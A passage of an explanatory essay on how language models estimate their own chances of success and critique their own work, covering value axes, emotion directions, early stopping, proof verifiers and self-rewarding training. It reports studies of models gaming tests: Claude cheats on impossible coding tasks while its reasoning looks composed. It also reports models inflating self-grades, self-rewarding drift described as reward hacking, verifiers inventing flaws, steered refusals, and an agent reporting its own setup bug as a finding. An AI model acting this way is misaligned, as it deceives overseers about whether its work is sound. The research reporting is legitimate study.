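Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a direction of this kind in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using a guessing game. The player has to rewrite a paragraph so that it meets a hidden rule, such as containing a dash, and learns only whether each attempt scored +1 or −1. Once the player has worked out the rule, its first attempt at every later paragraph succeeds. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write out 300 of these games in Qwen's style so that they could choose when the player discovered the rule.

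They then recorded Qwen's activations on the first paragraph after the discovery. They averaged the activations over the words after the dash and subtracted the average over the words before it. The player has already found the rule by this stage, so it can be sure of a point at the dash. The difference, averaged over all the games, is the value axis.

On 25 held-out rules, the axis separated words before the rule was met from words after it with an AUROC above 0.95. But the words after it also come later in the paragraph, so an axis that tracked only position might pass this test too. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have picked up something incidental to the game, though their results on other tasks are harder to explain that way.

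On 455 competition maths questions, the axis separated answers that Qwen later called correct from those it called incorrect, with an AUROC above 0.75. This tests the axis against the model's own judgements, which can be wrong. The reading on the axis also fell sharply just before the model wrote phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually" and changed course.

Steering upwards made the model backtrack less and say more often that a half-finished solution would succeed. Steering downwards did the opposite. When the researchers asked the model whether the answer would be *incorrect*, the effect on its replies reversed, so the axis doesn't simply make the model say yes. In programming, upward steering produced shorter solutions with fewer comments, and downward steering produced long ones with rambling explanations. Steering the biologist upwards would have made her dismiss her failed control, while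 steering her downwards would have made her recheck her script and perhaps everything else.

The axis is a less reliable guide to whether the work is good. Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen correct and damaged versions of 225 programs, and the correct ones had higher readings on average. The gap was largest when they had shuffled the lines, and next largest when they had replaced the variable names with single letters, which makes a program harder to read but doesn't stop it working. Programs with real bugs were harder to distinguish from correct ones. The axis seems to respond to whether code looks orderly at least as much as to whether it works.

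### Confidence from an irrelevant source

Training can also attach value to something unrelated to success. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer one arbitrary word each, such as "grapefruit", by showing them pairs of answers with one marked as better. The preferred word had the highest reading among the options in 21% of trials before training, about chance, and in 36% afterwards.

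The researchers then asked 20 of these models to use their preferred word when naming things in a program. The models wrote fewer comments and fewer lines, as they had under upward steering. Other words had no such effect. Models trained to avoid a word became more long-winded when they had to use it.

People made a similar mistake in the anagram experiments, where the pleasure of unscrambling a word made an unrelated claim seem truer. The model's mistake came from a reward. If developers reward a stylistic habit that happens to accompany good answers, the model may become more confident and check its work less whenever it uses that style.

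### Neurons for value and for surprise

The value axis spreads over all 4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B's activations. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, asked whether a few of those numbers, which they call neurons, hold most of the information. They trained a probe to estimate a model's chance of success, then deleted the inputs it relied on least. Fewer than 1% of the neurons, which they call *value neurons*, predicted success about as well as the full set.

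The forecasts were only modestly accurate before the model had written anything. Across four small models and two sets of questions, their average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for a forecast that used only the length of the question, so much of the early forecast may reflect simple signs of difficulty. By the end of the answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons that track prediction errors. They split each solution into paragraphs, estimated the value at the end of each one by having the model finish from there several times, and trained a second probe to predict how the value changed between paragraphs. A small set of neurons was again enough to do this. The researchers named them *dopamine neurons*, after the brain cells that signal prediction errors. In one example, such a neuron peaked when the model found the key step, and in another it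 dipped when the model made a mistake.

This is better evidence of a running forecast than the value neurons are, because it concerns changes within a single attempt. But Xu and colleagues trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs that moved the chance of success by more than 0.3. The biologist's failed control would have qualified, but her pilot and the discovery of her bug would have fallen just short of that threshold. Three models solved an average of 72.3% of competition problems when the researchers used the probe to choose the best of four possible next paragraphs, compared with 66.1% when the researchers chose at random.

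To test whether the value neurons matter, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% in one layer to zero. The table shows the percentage of right answers when they did this in the second layer of a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Intact model | Value neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| Grade-school maths | 93.0 | 52.8 |
| School science questions | 82.2 | 66.2 |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 42.6 | 46.2 |
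| Factual recall (EntityQuestions) | 27.2 | 24.2 |

Setting the chosen neurons to zero cut the score on competition maths to 20.3%, averaged over four layers, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. The chosen neurons are important for reasoning, but this doesn't show that their job is to represent value. A model that had lost only its sense of how it was doing should still solve easy problems. In one layer, though, the score fell to 1.2%, which suggests that the model had lost something more basic. Xu and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and note that the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, which the network might need for other reasons.

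### Desperation and calm

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for emotions instead of value, in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. The resulting directions respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives an example in which a user reports taking a painkiller. As the dose in the message rises to a dangerous level, the reading for "afraid" rises and the one for "calm" falls.

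Sofroniew and colleagues then gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allowed. The reading for "desperate" rose after the first failed test and kept rising as more attempts failed. It stayed high while the model considered a shortcut that worked only for the kind of list in the tests, and fell when the shortcut passed.

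Steering the model showed that the pattern affects its behaviour. Across seven such tasks, the model cheated in about 5% of attempts when the researchers pushed "desperate" down and about 70% when they pushed it up. "Calm" had the opposite effect, with cheating most common when they pushed it down. With "desperate" pushed up, the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed composed while it cheated, so a reader would have seen no sign of pressure.

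A low reading on the value axis and a high one for "desperate" both occur when work is going badly, but they have different effects, which a single score for how well things are going would miss. Low value made Qwen doubt its work and try another approach, while desperation made Claude cut corners. After the failed control, a doubtful biologist would recheck her script, and a desperate one might leave the control out of her paper.

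### How much like a mood?

Nobody trained these patterns into the models on purpose. Sofroniew and colleagues think most of them come from pretraining, when a model learns to predict human writing, because frustrated and satisfied customers write different things. Later training changed how strongly the patterns respond, making Sonnet 4.5's readings more brooding and gloomy, and less playful.

Similar patterns exist in other models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the story method on two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In each, the main axis along which the emotion directions differ correlates with how pleasant people rate the emotions, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 for Claude. The study didn't test steering, so whether these patterns affect the two models' behaviour is still open.

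Reinforcement learning seems to draw on a pattern that language models already have. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes training models to navigate a maze that had no emotional associations. The researchers then extracted one direction in the models' activations from the rewarded paths and another from the punished ones. The punishment direction lined up with negative emotions. Steering with it on unrelated tasks made models express doubt, refuse requests and backtrack excessively, even if they had never encountered the maze. This resembles the simple, general sense of good and bad that Sutskever thinks people bring to every new task, though he attributes that sense to evolution, and the models seem to have acquired theirs from human writing.

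In their timing, the emotion readings are closer to gut reactions than to moods. A person's mood combines the effects of many past events, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that the readings mostly concern the text the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story, the readings follow the character's emotions. The researchers found no lasting emotional state, although a model could reconstruct one by looking back at earlier parts of a conversation.

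None of this shows that the models feel anything. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust compares this use of the word "emotion" to a laptop's "memory", which stores and retrieves things without any experience of remembering. She hopes such models can help explain what emotions are for. The Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, considers it debatable whether the models' computations can teach us about those in brains.

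### Using the forecast to decide when to stop

If a model's activations contain an estimate of its chances, developers can use it to abandon hopeless attempts. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a small probe on the activations from completed maths answers, using the final result as the label at every token. They then stopped an attempt as soon as

V(sₜ) < r

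where r is the value of the best alternative, such as passing the question to a person or a stronger model. With a perfect forecast, they proved, this rule never does worse on average than finishing every attempt, because it gives up only continuations that are worth less than r.

The rule also worked with an imperfect forecast. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, solves 16% of a set of olympiad questions. When the rule abandoned 90% of the model's attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right. The best methods that decided before the attempt began, or at one fixed point in it, reached 34%. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that solves 43% of the questions, the figures were 91% and 75%. A probe trained on grade-school problems worked almost as well on the olympiad questions as one trained on olympiad questions.

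The rule can still quit too early, because it ignores what a little more work might reveal. After the failed control, the biologist's chance of success is 0.15. If a new project would have a chance of 0.20, the rule tells her to switch. But suppose she has a one in four chance of finding a bug that would raise her estimate to 0.45, and that she can switch to the new project if she finds nothing. Her overall chance is then

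0.25 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.26

so checking the script first is better, unless the two weeks it takes cost her more than the difference. Davidov and colleagues allow for this in their proofs. A rule that waits until a fixed point can beat theirs when attempts that look bad early on later recover.

### A hard task or a failing attempt?

The critics with a high explained variance may only have recognised easy problems, and a forecast used for stopping can look accurate for the same reason. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two software tasks that the same agent tried ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A forecaster that gives every run of a task the same score, higher for the easier task, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.50 within each task.

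This matters for the stopping rule because the decision to quit depends on the attempt in progress. In the olympiad experiment, forecasts made during the attempt were better than those made before it, so the attempt added information. But some of that information may have been about how hard the problem was rather than how well the attempt was going.

On longer agent tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early forecasts had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing attempts by the same model at the same task, whether the forecasts came from probes on activations or from methods that only watched what the agent did. Forecasts improved later in the attempts. Early stopping became worthwhile only at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. *Continue or Restart?* (2026), based on 147,002 attempts by coding agents, also found that early forecasts within a task were close to chance.

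In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), probes on small models playing a text game predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86 after one round, although the figures appear to pool different tasks. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a separate monitor, trained on a coding agent's past attempts, that stops unpromising new attempts and starts again. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that it reduced the text the agent processed by 15% to 20%, while wrongly stopping 5% of the attempts that would have succeeded.

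Early forecasts fail partly because agents change direction. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models answer difficult research questions by searching the web and state their confidence after each step. At the end, that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither it nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60. In one set of questions, agents abandoned at least one line of search in 87% of attempts, and the average was 8.5 per attempt. Confidence became much more informative after the last change of direction.

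The value axis may have the same limitation. A reading that falls just before the model backtracks reflects only how the current approach is going, while a true value function also counts the chance that the model will find a better one. These are nearly the same in a short maths problem but can differ a lot in a long project.

Li and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to try again. That makes sense for a web search, which an agent can quickly repeat, but the biologist would need another project's worth of time.

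## Can a model judge its own work?

A forecast in a model's activations is hard to use, because someone has to train a probe to read it. It is simpler to ask the model what it thinks of its work. Developers use this self-critique, which can be in words or a score, in three ways:

1. The model writes an answer, criticises it and writes a new version, until the criticism turns up nothing or it reaches a limit.
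2. The model writes several answers, grades each one and hands in the one with the highest grade.
3. Developers use the model's grades as rewards, so that training produces more of what it graded highly.

A wrong judgment does the least harm when the model is choosing among its answers, because at worst it returns a poor answer it had already written. When it is revising an answer, a wrong judgment can turn a right one into a wrong one. In training, a wrong judgment changes the model itself, so the mistake carries over to later problems.

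### Revising without outside help

Aman Madaan and colleagues popularised revision in 2023 with *Self-Refine*, in which one language model wrote, critiqued and revised its own output without extra training. On seven tasks, such as writing dialogue and speeding up code, revision improved results by about 20 percentage points on average, as judged by people and automatic measures. It hardly helped with maths, where ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its solutions was that everything looked good.

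Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues tested this more strictly in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to review their own answers without saying which were wrong. GPT-4's score on grade-school maths fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. Scores rose when the researchers let a model revise only its wrong answers, and Huang's team pointed out that some earlier successes had relied on this kind of help.

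A fairly good critic can lower a model's score on easy problems and raise it on hard ones. Suppose the critic wrongly objects to 10% of the model's right answers and catches half of its wrong ones. The model then spoils the right answers and fixes the wrong ones that the critic objected to. A model that starts with 95 right answers out of 100 loses 9.5 and gains 2.5, so it ends with 88. A model that starts with 50 loses 5 and gains 25, so it ends with 70.

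In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models to correct themselves, using a method called SCoRe. A model rewarded only for its second attempt tends to give its best answer first and then change nothing. To avoid this, they first trained the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would write. They then trained both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. On competition maths, second attempts were 11.2 points less accurate than first attempts before training and 4.4 points more accurate after it.

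The trained model revised without help, but its training depended on problems with known answers. That requirement rules out proofs, which have no final answer to check, and most research.

### A model that grades its own proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to critique its own proofs. They had noticed that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. Their system has a verifier, a second check on the verifier, and a prover that learns to grade its own proofs.

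To train the verifier, they collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw got 0. The verifier reads a proof without seeing a reference solution, lists the flaws it finds and gives its own grade. Its reward is

1 − |verifier's grade − expert's grade|

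The verifier can still get the full reward if it gives a bad proof the right grade but invents the flaws. Mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's lists of flaws, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned from those scores to judge whether the flaws are real and justify the grade. The verifier's reward is now multiplied by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before. Experts' scores would have been better evidence of improvement, because the verifier was trained to satisfy the meta-verifier.

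The prover had the weakness that *Self-Refine* had run into. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore gave it a reward with two parts:

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

In the table, s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the prover's own grade, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the prover's written self-assessment. We assume m is 1 unless noted otherwise in the last column.

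| Verifier's grade | Prover's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 at most, less if m is below 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that has failed scores higher if it admits this, but it scores far higher if it finds and fixes the flaw before submitting the proof.

The formula teaches the prover to report which outcome is more likely, but not how likely it is. Suppose its proof has a 60% chance of being right and any flaw would be fatal. Grading itself 1 earns an average of 0.60 in the bracket, 0.5 earns 0.50, and 0 earns 0.40, so the prover should grade itself 1. A critic trained on squared error would have learned to answer 0.60. The biologist would need that kind of estimate to decide whether a project at 0.15 is worth another two weeks.

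As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new graded proofs to keep up. Shao and colleagues automated the grading. They ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier vote on every analysis that reported a flaw. The proof got the lowest grade any analysis had given it, if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave that grade. A proof in which no run found a real flaw got a 1, and they discarded unclear cases or passed them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, no person graded any proofs, and spot checks showed that the automatic grades agreed well with expert opinion.

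### Does the grading work?

In one test, the prover kept revising a proof until it gave the proof full marks or had made eight attempts. It did this 32 times for each of 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The average proof improved with more attempts, and the proof that the prover graded highest was much better than the average one. Its self-critique was useful for revising proofs and for choosing among them, though the team again measured proof quality with its own verifier.

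For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used much more computing. They started with 64 proofs of each problem and ran 64 checks on each proof. In every round they kept the 64 best proofs and paired each with eight of its checks, preferring checks that had found a flaw. The model then wrote a new proof from each pair, which made 512 new proofs a round. They stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

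Mathematicians graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad. On China's 2024 national olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on a fifth. Both scores would have earned a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90.

Models have since gone well beyond contest problems, so the system's scores now matter less than how well its verdicts matched the experts'. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and when it failed a problem, it had usually identified real flaws in its own proof. The sample is only 24 problems, but the proofs were graded by people rather than by the team's own verifier.

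### Getting paid for one's own assessments

DeepSeek's system grades finished proofs. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an agent assess itself at every step and used the assessments as a reward. This is the closest machine version so far of a researcher who learns from her own sense of how the work is going.

Before each action, the agent writes a short reason and a label for its latest step: positive if it brought the task closer to completion, negative if it wasted time or did harm, and otherwise neutral. It then reads this assessment as it chooses the next action. In training, the labels also count as rewards of +0.1, −0.1 and 0:

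R = (outcome reward) + λ × (sum of the label rewards)

The weight λ stays at 0 for the first 40 training steps, rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70, and falls back to 0 by step 80. The agent therefore first learns to make useful assessments, then learns from them, and finally trains on the outcome alone.

Wang and colleagues trained three small models, with 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the average percentage of tasks they completed.

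| Test | Outcome reward only | Agent also reads its own assessments | Agent reads them and trains on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks | 81.0 | 88.3 | 94.0 |
| Simulated science experiments | 55.3 | 61.5 | 64.2 |
| Online shopping | 56.5 | 67.7 | 71.6 |

The full method gained an average of 12 points. About two thirds of that came from having the agent assess its progress before it acted, and the rest from rewarding it for the assessments. Even without training, one model's success on the household tasks rose from 20.3% to 58.6% when it wrote assessments, but on the science experiments it rose only from 9.9% to 10.4%. The agent could judge its progress in a tidy, familiar setting but could barely do so in a less familiar one, which is a bad sign for judging progress in new research.

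### What happens when the verdict is the reward

The labels can also reward unnecessary steps. A household task allows up to 50 steps, so an agent that labelled every step positive would collect 5 points, five times the reward for finishing the task. Wang and colleagues phase out the label rewards because they are not changes in a potential, so nothing cancels them later.

They tested the timing on the shopping task with the smallest model. Outcome reward alone gave a score of 32.0%, and letting the agent read its own assessments raised this to 49.2%. When the labels counted as rewards from the first step, the score was 39.7%, because the agent was learning from judgements it couldn't yet make. When the labels kept their full weight to the end, the score was 53.2%, compared with 56.3% for the full schedule.

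Teaching the small model to imitate the assessments of a better judge, a model with 32 billion parameters, didn't solve the problem. When the team then trained the small model as before, training became unstable and the gains didn't last. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because the assessments it learned from covered a fixed set of past attempts, while the agent's behaviour kept changing. A critic becomes outdated in a similar way when the model it assesses improves.

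All of these experiments kept the outcome reward in the total. An earlier method relied more heavily on the model's own scores. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had a model answer a request several times and score each answer out of 5, then trained it to prefer its highest-scored answers to its lowest-scored ones. Two rounds of this raised the share of comparisons it won against GPT-4 Turbo from about 10% to 20%, with a GPT-4 model as the judge. The answers also more than doubled in length, which the researchers thought might explain part of the gain.

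If a model that judges its own work is biased toward long answers, it scores them highly, learns to write more of them, and scores those highly too. Its scores can't show whether the longer answers were better or the bias raised their scores. This kind of *drift* is reward hacking in which the same model writes and scores the answers. Without a final outcome to check the scores against, nothing corrects the inflated reward.

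Developers need to check judges of this kind against actual outcomes, as Zhang recommends for learned forecasts. DeepSeek similarly checked the automated proof labels by occasionally comparing them with expert grades.

### When the judge shares the writer's errors

More rounds of checking make up for a weak judge only if it makes different mistakes each time. Suppose a model writes 100 flawed drafts, its judge misses 80% of the flaws on a first reading, and the model correctly repairs every flaw the judge finds. The judge might miss flaws for any of these reasons:

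- It misses them by luck, and has a fresh 20% chance of noticing each one on every reading.
- It can never see 60 of the 100 flaws, because the writer's misunderstanding is also its own, and it notices each of the other 40 half of the time.
- It can never see 80 of them, and always notices the other 20.

| Rounds of checking | Flawed drafts left if misses are luck | If it is blind to 60 | If it is blind to 80 |
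|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 33 | 61 | 80 |
| 10 | 11 | 60 | 80 |
| 64 | 0 | 60 | 80 |

These judges are indistinguishable after one round, but after 64 rounds their approvals differ greatly in reliability. If the model had also written 100 sound drafts and the judge had approved them all, nearly every approved draft would be sound in the first case, but only 56% would be in the last.

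Shao and colleagues built their method on the idea that a proof is more likely to be valid if many attempts to find a flaw have failed. That holds to the extent that the verifier misses flaws by chance rather than because of blind spots. There was some reason to worry about blind spots, because the prover started each round of training as a copy of the verifier, and a single model did both jobs in the contest tests. The experts' grades suggest that this model had few blind spots on contest problems.

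A model has more chances to repeat its own errors when it checks its research than when it checks its proofs, because everything needed to check a proof is on the page. The biologist's mistake was in a script that had swapped the labels on some plates, and she could have reread her conclusions 64 times without noticing it. She needed information from outside her reasoning, such as a film with known labels. Step scorers trained on people's labels have blind spots too, but these can differ from the writer's.

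### Does a model prefer its own work?

A model can also rate its own writing too highly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* defines *self-preference* as a model's tendency to score its own outputs higher than texts by people or other models, relative to the scores that human annotators give. In that paper, swapping the labels that told a model who had written each text reversed the preference for some models and datasets, so in those cases the preference depended partly on the stated author.

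There are less troubling explanations for a model's preference for its own answers. The answers may be better, or the model may like text that looks familiar. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier studies which found that models still favour their own judgements, and those of models from the same family, after researchers account for quality. The paper also suggests that a model may write in a style it considers good, as a person might imitate an admired author. The model would then prefer that style, whoever wrote the text.

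In *AIs Favoring AIs*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between two products or two academic papers, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently leaned towards the one the language model had described.

Those models are old, and a smaller, more recent test described by AI Digest had mixed results. Claude and Gemini judges gave higher scores to answers labelled as their own, with the largest increases for weak answers, while a GPT judge's scores didn't change. Gemini correctly identified 87% of its own texts, but it attributed 106 of all 120 texts to itself, so it could have done this without recognising its own writing.

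Self-preference hardly matters when a model chooses among its own answers, since it wrote all of them. A preference for a particular style matters more, because fluent wrong answers have that style too. Self-preference can also make a model stop revising too early, if it prefers its own draft to a better answer.

### Real research tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own work in autumn 2026. In the October round, six models each did 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

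*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how Epoch graded models' work against the standards it uses for employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards on average. They did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

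In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Self-preference could be one reason. A model that gets one attempt at a task can still revise its draft before submitting it, but it has little reason to if it overrates the draft. Epoch's staff chose the tasks and set the standard, so other employers might have graded the same work differently.

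In the October round, GPT-6 Astra also made a mistake very like the biologist's. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues recognised them as a flaw in the setup. Dunbar's biochemists, who blamed the method first whenever a result surprised them, would probably have started by checking the limit.

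## What can such signals learn from when research outcomes come slowly?

Experienced scientists check the setup first because faulty setups have fooled them many times, and they usually found the mistake within days or weeks. They have a much harder time learning to predict whether a whole line of research will succeed, because they see few outcomes, and those come years apart.

A forecast is *calibrated* if events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. Suppose the biologist writes down a probability of success at the start of each of the eighty projects in her career, and gives twenty of them 60%. If she is well calibrated, about twelve of those twenty will succeed. If such projects succeed only 40% of the time, about eight will, but she would still get ten or more successes by luck in about one career out of four. She might not learn from even a lifetime of honest records that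 she was far too hopeful, and she would learn less if the records left out the projects she quit. If her sense of progress is any good, she must have developed it from something more plentiful than finished projects.

### Where a person's sense of progress could come from

Evolution is one candidate. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, and a much more fixed steering subsystem. The steering subsystem sends signals that resemble the reward functions used to train AI, but are more varied and differ between species. In this sense, evolution built "a teacher inside the same brain". Richard Sutton, interviewed by Patel in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, described an animal's reward as gaining pleasure and avoiding pain, and thought the reward should also include understanding its surroundings better.

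Inherited rewards like these could keep the biologist interested in her protein for years. But she can't use them to judge whether 0.15 is the right estimate after a failed control, because her ancestors never ran controls.

Practice on tasks with quick answers could teach her more. She has spent years on exam problems, standard tests and computer code, and has looked at thousands of films of cells. That practice trains her to notice an unsound step, such as a blurred film or a badly chosen control, but it is less clear that it teaches her which projects are promising. The students in Metcalfe and Wiebe's experiment had presumably done years of marked algebra homework, and they predicted their results much better on algebra than on insight problems. Lack of practice may not explain the whole difference, but practice on algebra clearly hadn't made them good at predicting their results on insight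 problems.

She can also get quick verdicts by running small experiments. If she wrote down a forecast before each of fifty tests a year, she would have 2,000 verdicts by the end of her career instead of eighty. Her forecasts of test results would become very well calibrated, but she could learn only from finished projects how often a good test result leads to a finding that replicates.

Learning from one's own later estimates narrows this gap. Patel asked Sutton how people build a company when the payoff may come once in ten years. Sutton pointed to temporal-difference learning, in which each increase in the founders' belief that they will succeed rewards the steps that led to it.

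Suppose the records of the biologist's laboratory show that projects with a clean control succeed 45% of the time and those with a failed one 15% of the time. She adopts a new kind of pilot experiment, and seven of the first ten projects that pass it go on to get a clean control. She can already estimate the chance of success after such a pilot:

0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.36

Her new estimate saves her the five years she would spend waiting for ten replications, but it is only as good as the old estimates it relies on. If a clean control leads to success only 25% of the time, the estimate should be 0.22, and she will make the same mistake with every pilot she judges this way.

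There is good evidence that brains learn like this over short delays. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine cells in monkeys as they learned that a signal meant juice. The cells responded to the juice at first, but to the signal once the monkeys had learned the link, as temporal-difference learning predicts. Andrew Barto told Communications of the ACM that the connection is obvious once one sees the data. But the monkeys waited only seconds for their juice, and a process that links events a few seconds apart may not link a pilot study to a replication two years later.

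Sutton also addressed the shortage of outcomes more directly, saying that people learn from everything they sense and that reward is a small part of it. They build a model of what leads to what, and every observation can improve it. Each time the biologist watches a gap close, she learns something about wounds, whether or not her project succeeds. With a good enough model, she could estimate a project's chances of success without having seen many projects end. But a research question usually concerns something the model doesn't yet cover.

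A researcher can also learn from other people's outcomes. Patel pointed out to Sutskever that the researchers Sutskever mentors learn by seeing his code and how he thinks, without needing a verifiable reward for each lesson. In his interview with Sutton, Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out on their own how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely. Young hunters copy their elders, whose methods come from many generations of trial and error. Sutton accepted this but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error and prediction.

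In slow research, colleagues' experience may add a lot to a biologist's own. Forty colleagues who have each seen eighty projects end have seen 3,200 outcomes between them. This experience helps her only if they tell her about the failures, which are less likely than successes to be published.

### Does skill at mathematics show that people simply learn better?

Sutskever thinks evolution explains only part of how well people learn, because people are reliably good at mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them for. He told Patel that this suggests people "might have just better machine learning, period".

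The argument has a gap, because a new skill can depend on old abilities. Writing is only about five thousand years old, but readers use much older abilities to recognise shapes and understand speech. Mathematicians could similarly rely on inherited abilities to plan, count and picture things in space.

Mathematics and programming also give quick feedback. A program runs or crashes, and a student can check an answer the same evening. Skill in these subjects shows that people learn well from quick checks, but it is weak evidence about how well they learn from slow ones. Reinforcement learning on language models also works best with quick checks.

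A better test would use a skill that is both recent and slow to check, such as judging research ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which 25 human experts and a language-model system predicted which of two ideas from AI papers had performed better. In natural language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. In AI safety, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers score research proposals for *TASTE*, and before any discussion the researchers' preferences agreed only about 53% of the time.

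Scientists may still have taste despite these results. The ideas in the first test came from conference papers, so researchers had already discarded the hopeless ones. The proposals in the second test all came from one AI model, which may have made them hard to tell apart. But neither result suggests a general learning ability that works well without feedback.

Sutskever's point holds in a narrower form, which is that people seem to need fewer examples than models and carry what they learn further. He observed that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data, yet knows what she knows more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. He also compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who does nearly as well after 100. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks models resemble the first. These comparisons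 don't settle whether people can also calibrate themselves on a handful of late outcomes.

### Citations as a teacher

Machines could in principle learn from the whole scientific record, which contains far more outcomes than any researcher sees. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as the outcome in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they made 720,341 pairs in which both papers came from the same field and period but one had many more citations. They then used GRPO to train models to pick the more cited paper from the two titles and abstracts.

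Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on 1,000 test pairs of papers from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. A correct answer counted only if the model gave the same verdict when the two papers swapped places, so independent guesses would have scored about 25%. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the training period, so what it learned about citations held up for at least a year.

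They then used the judge to train a second model that proposes follow-up ideas. The model writes several ideas from the same paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of four, an idea that beats two of the other three earns 0.67. The trained model's ideas won more comparisons than the original model's, but that test compared written ideas, not results.

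In one correct prediction, the judge picked a new training algorithm over a method for generating training instructions, reasoning that algorithms stay useful for longer while data methods change quickly. This is a reasonable guess about which paper other people will use, but it doesn't show whether either paper is right. A claim about wound healing, for example, can collect hundreds of citations before anyone fails to replicate it. The abstract of a finished paper also often reports its results, which a biologist choosing a project doesn't have yet.

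### Agreement with experts

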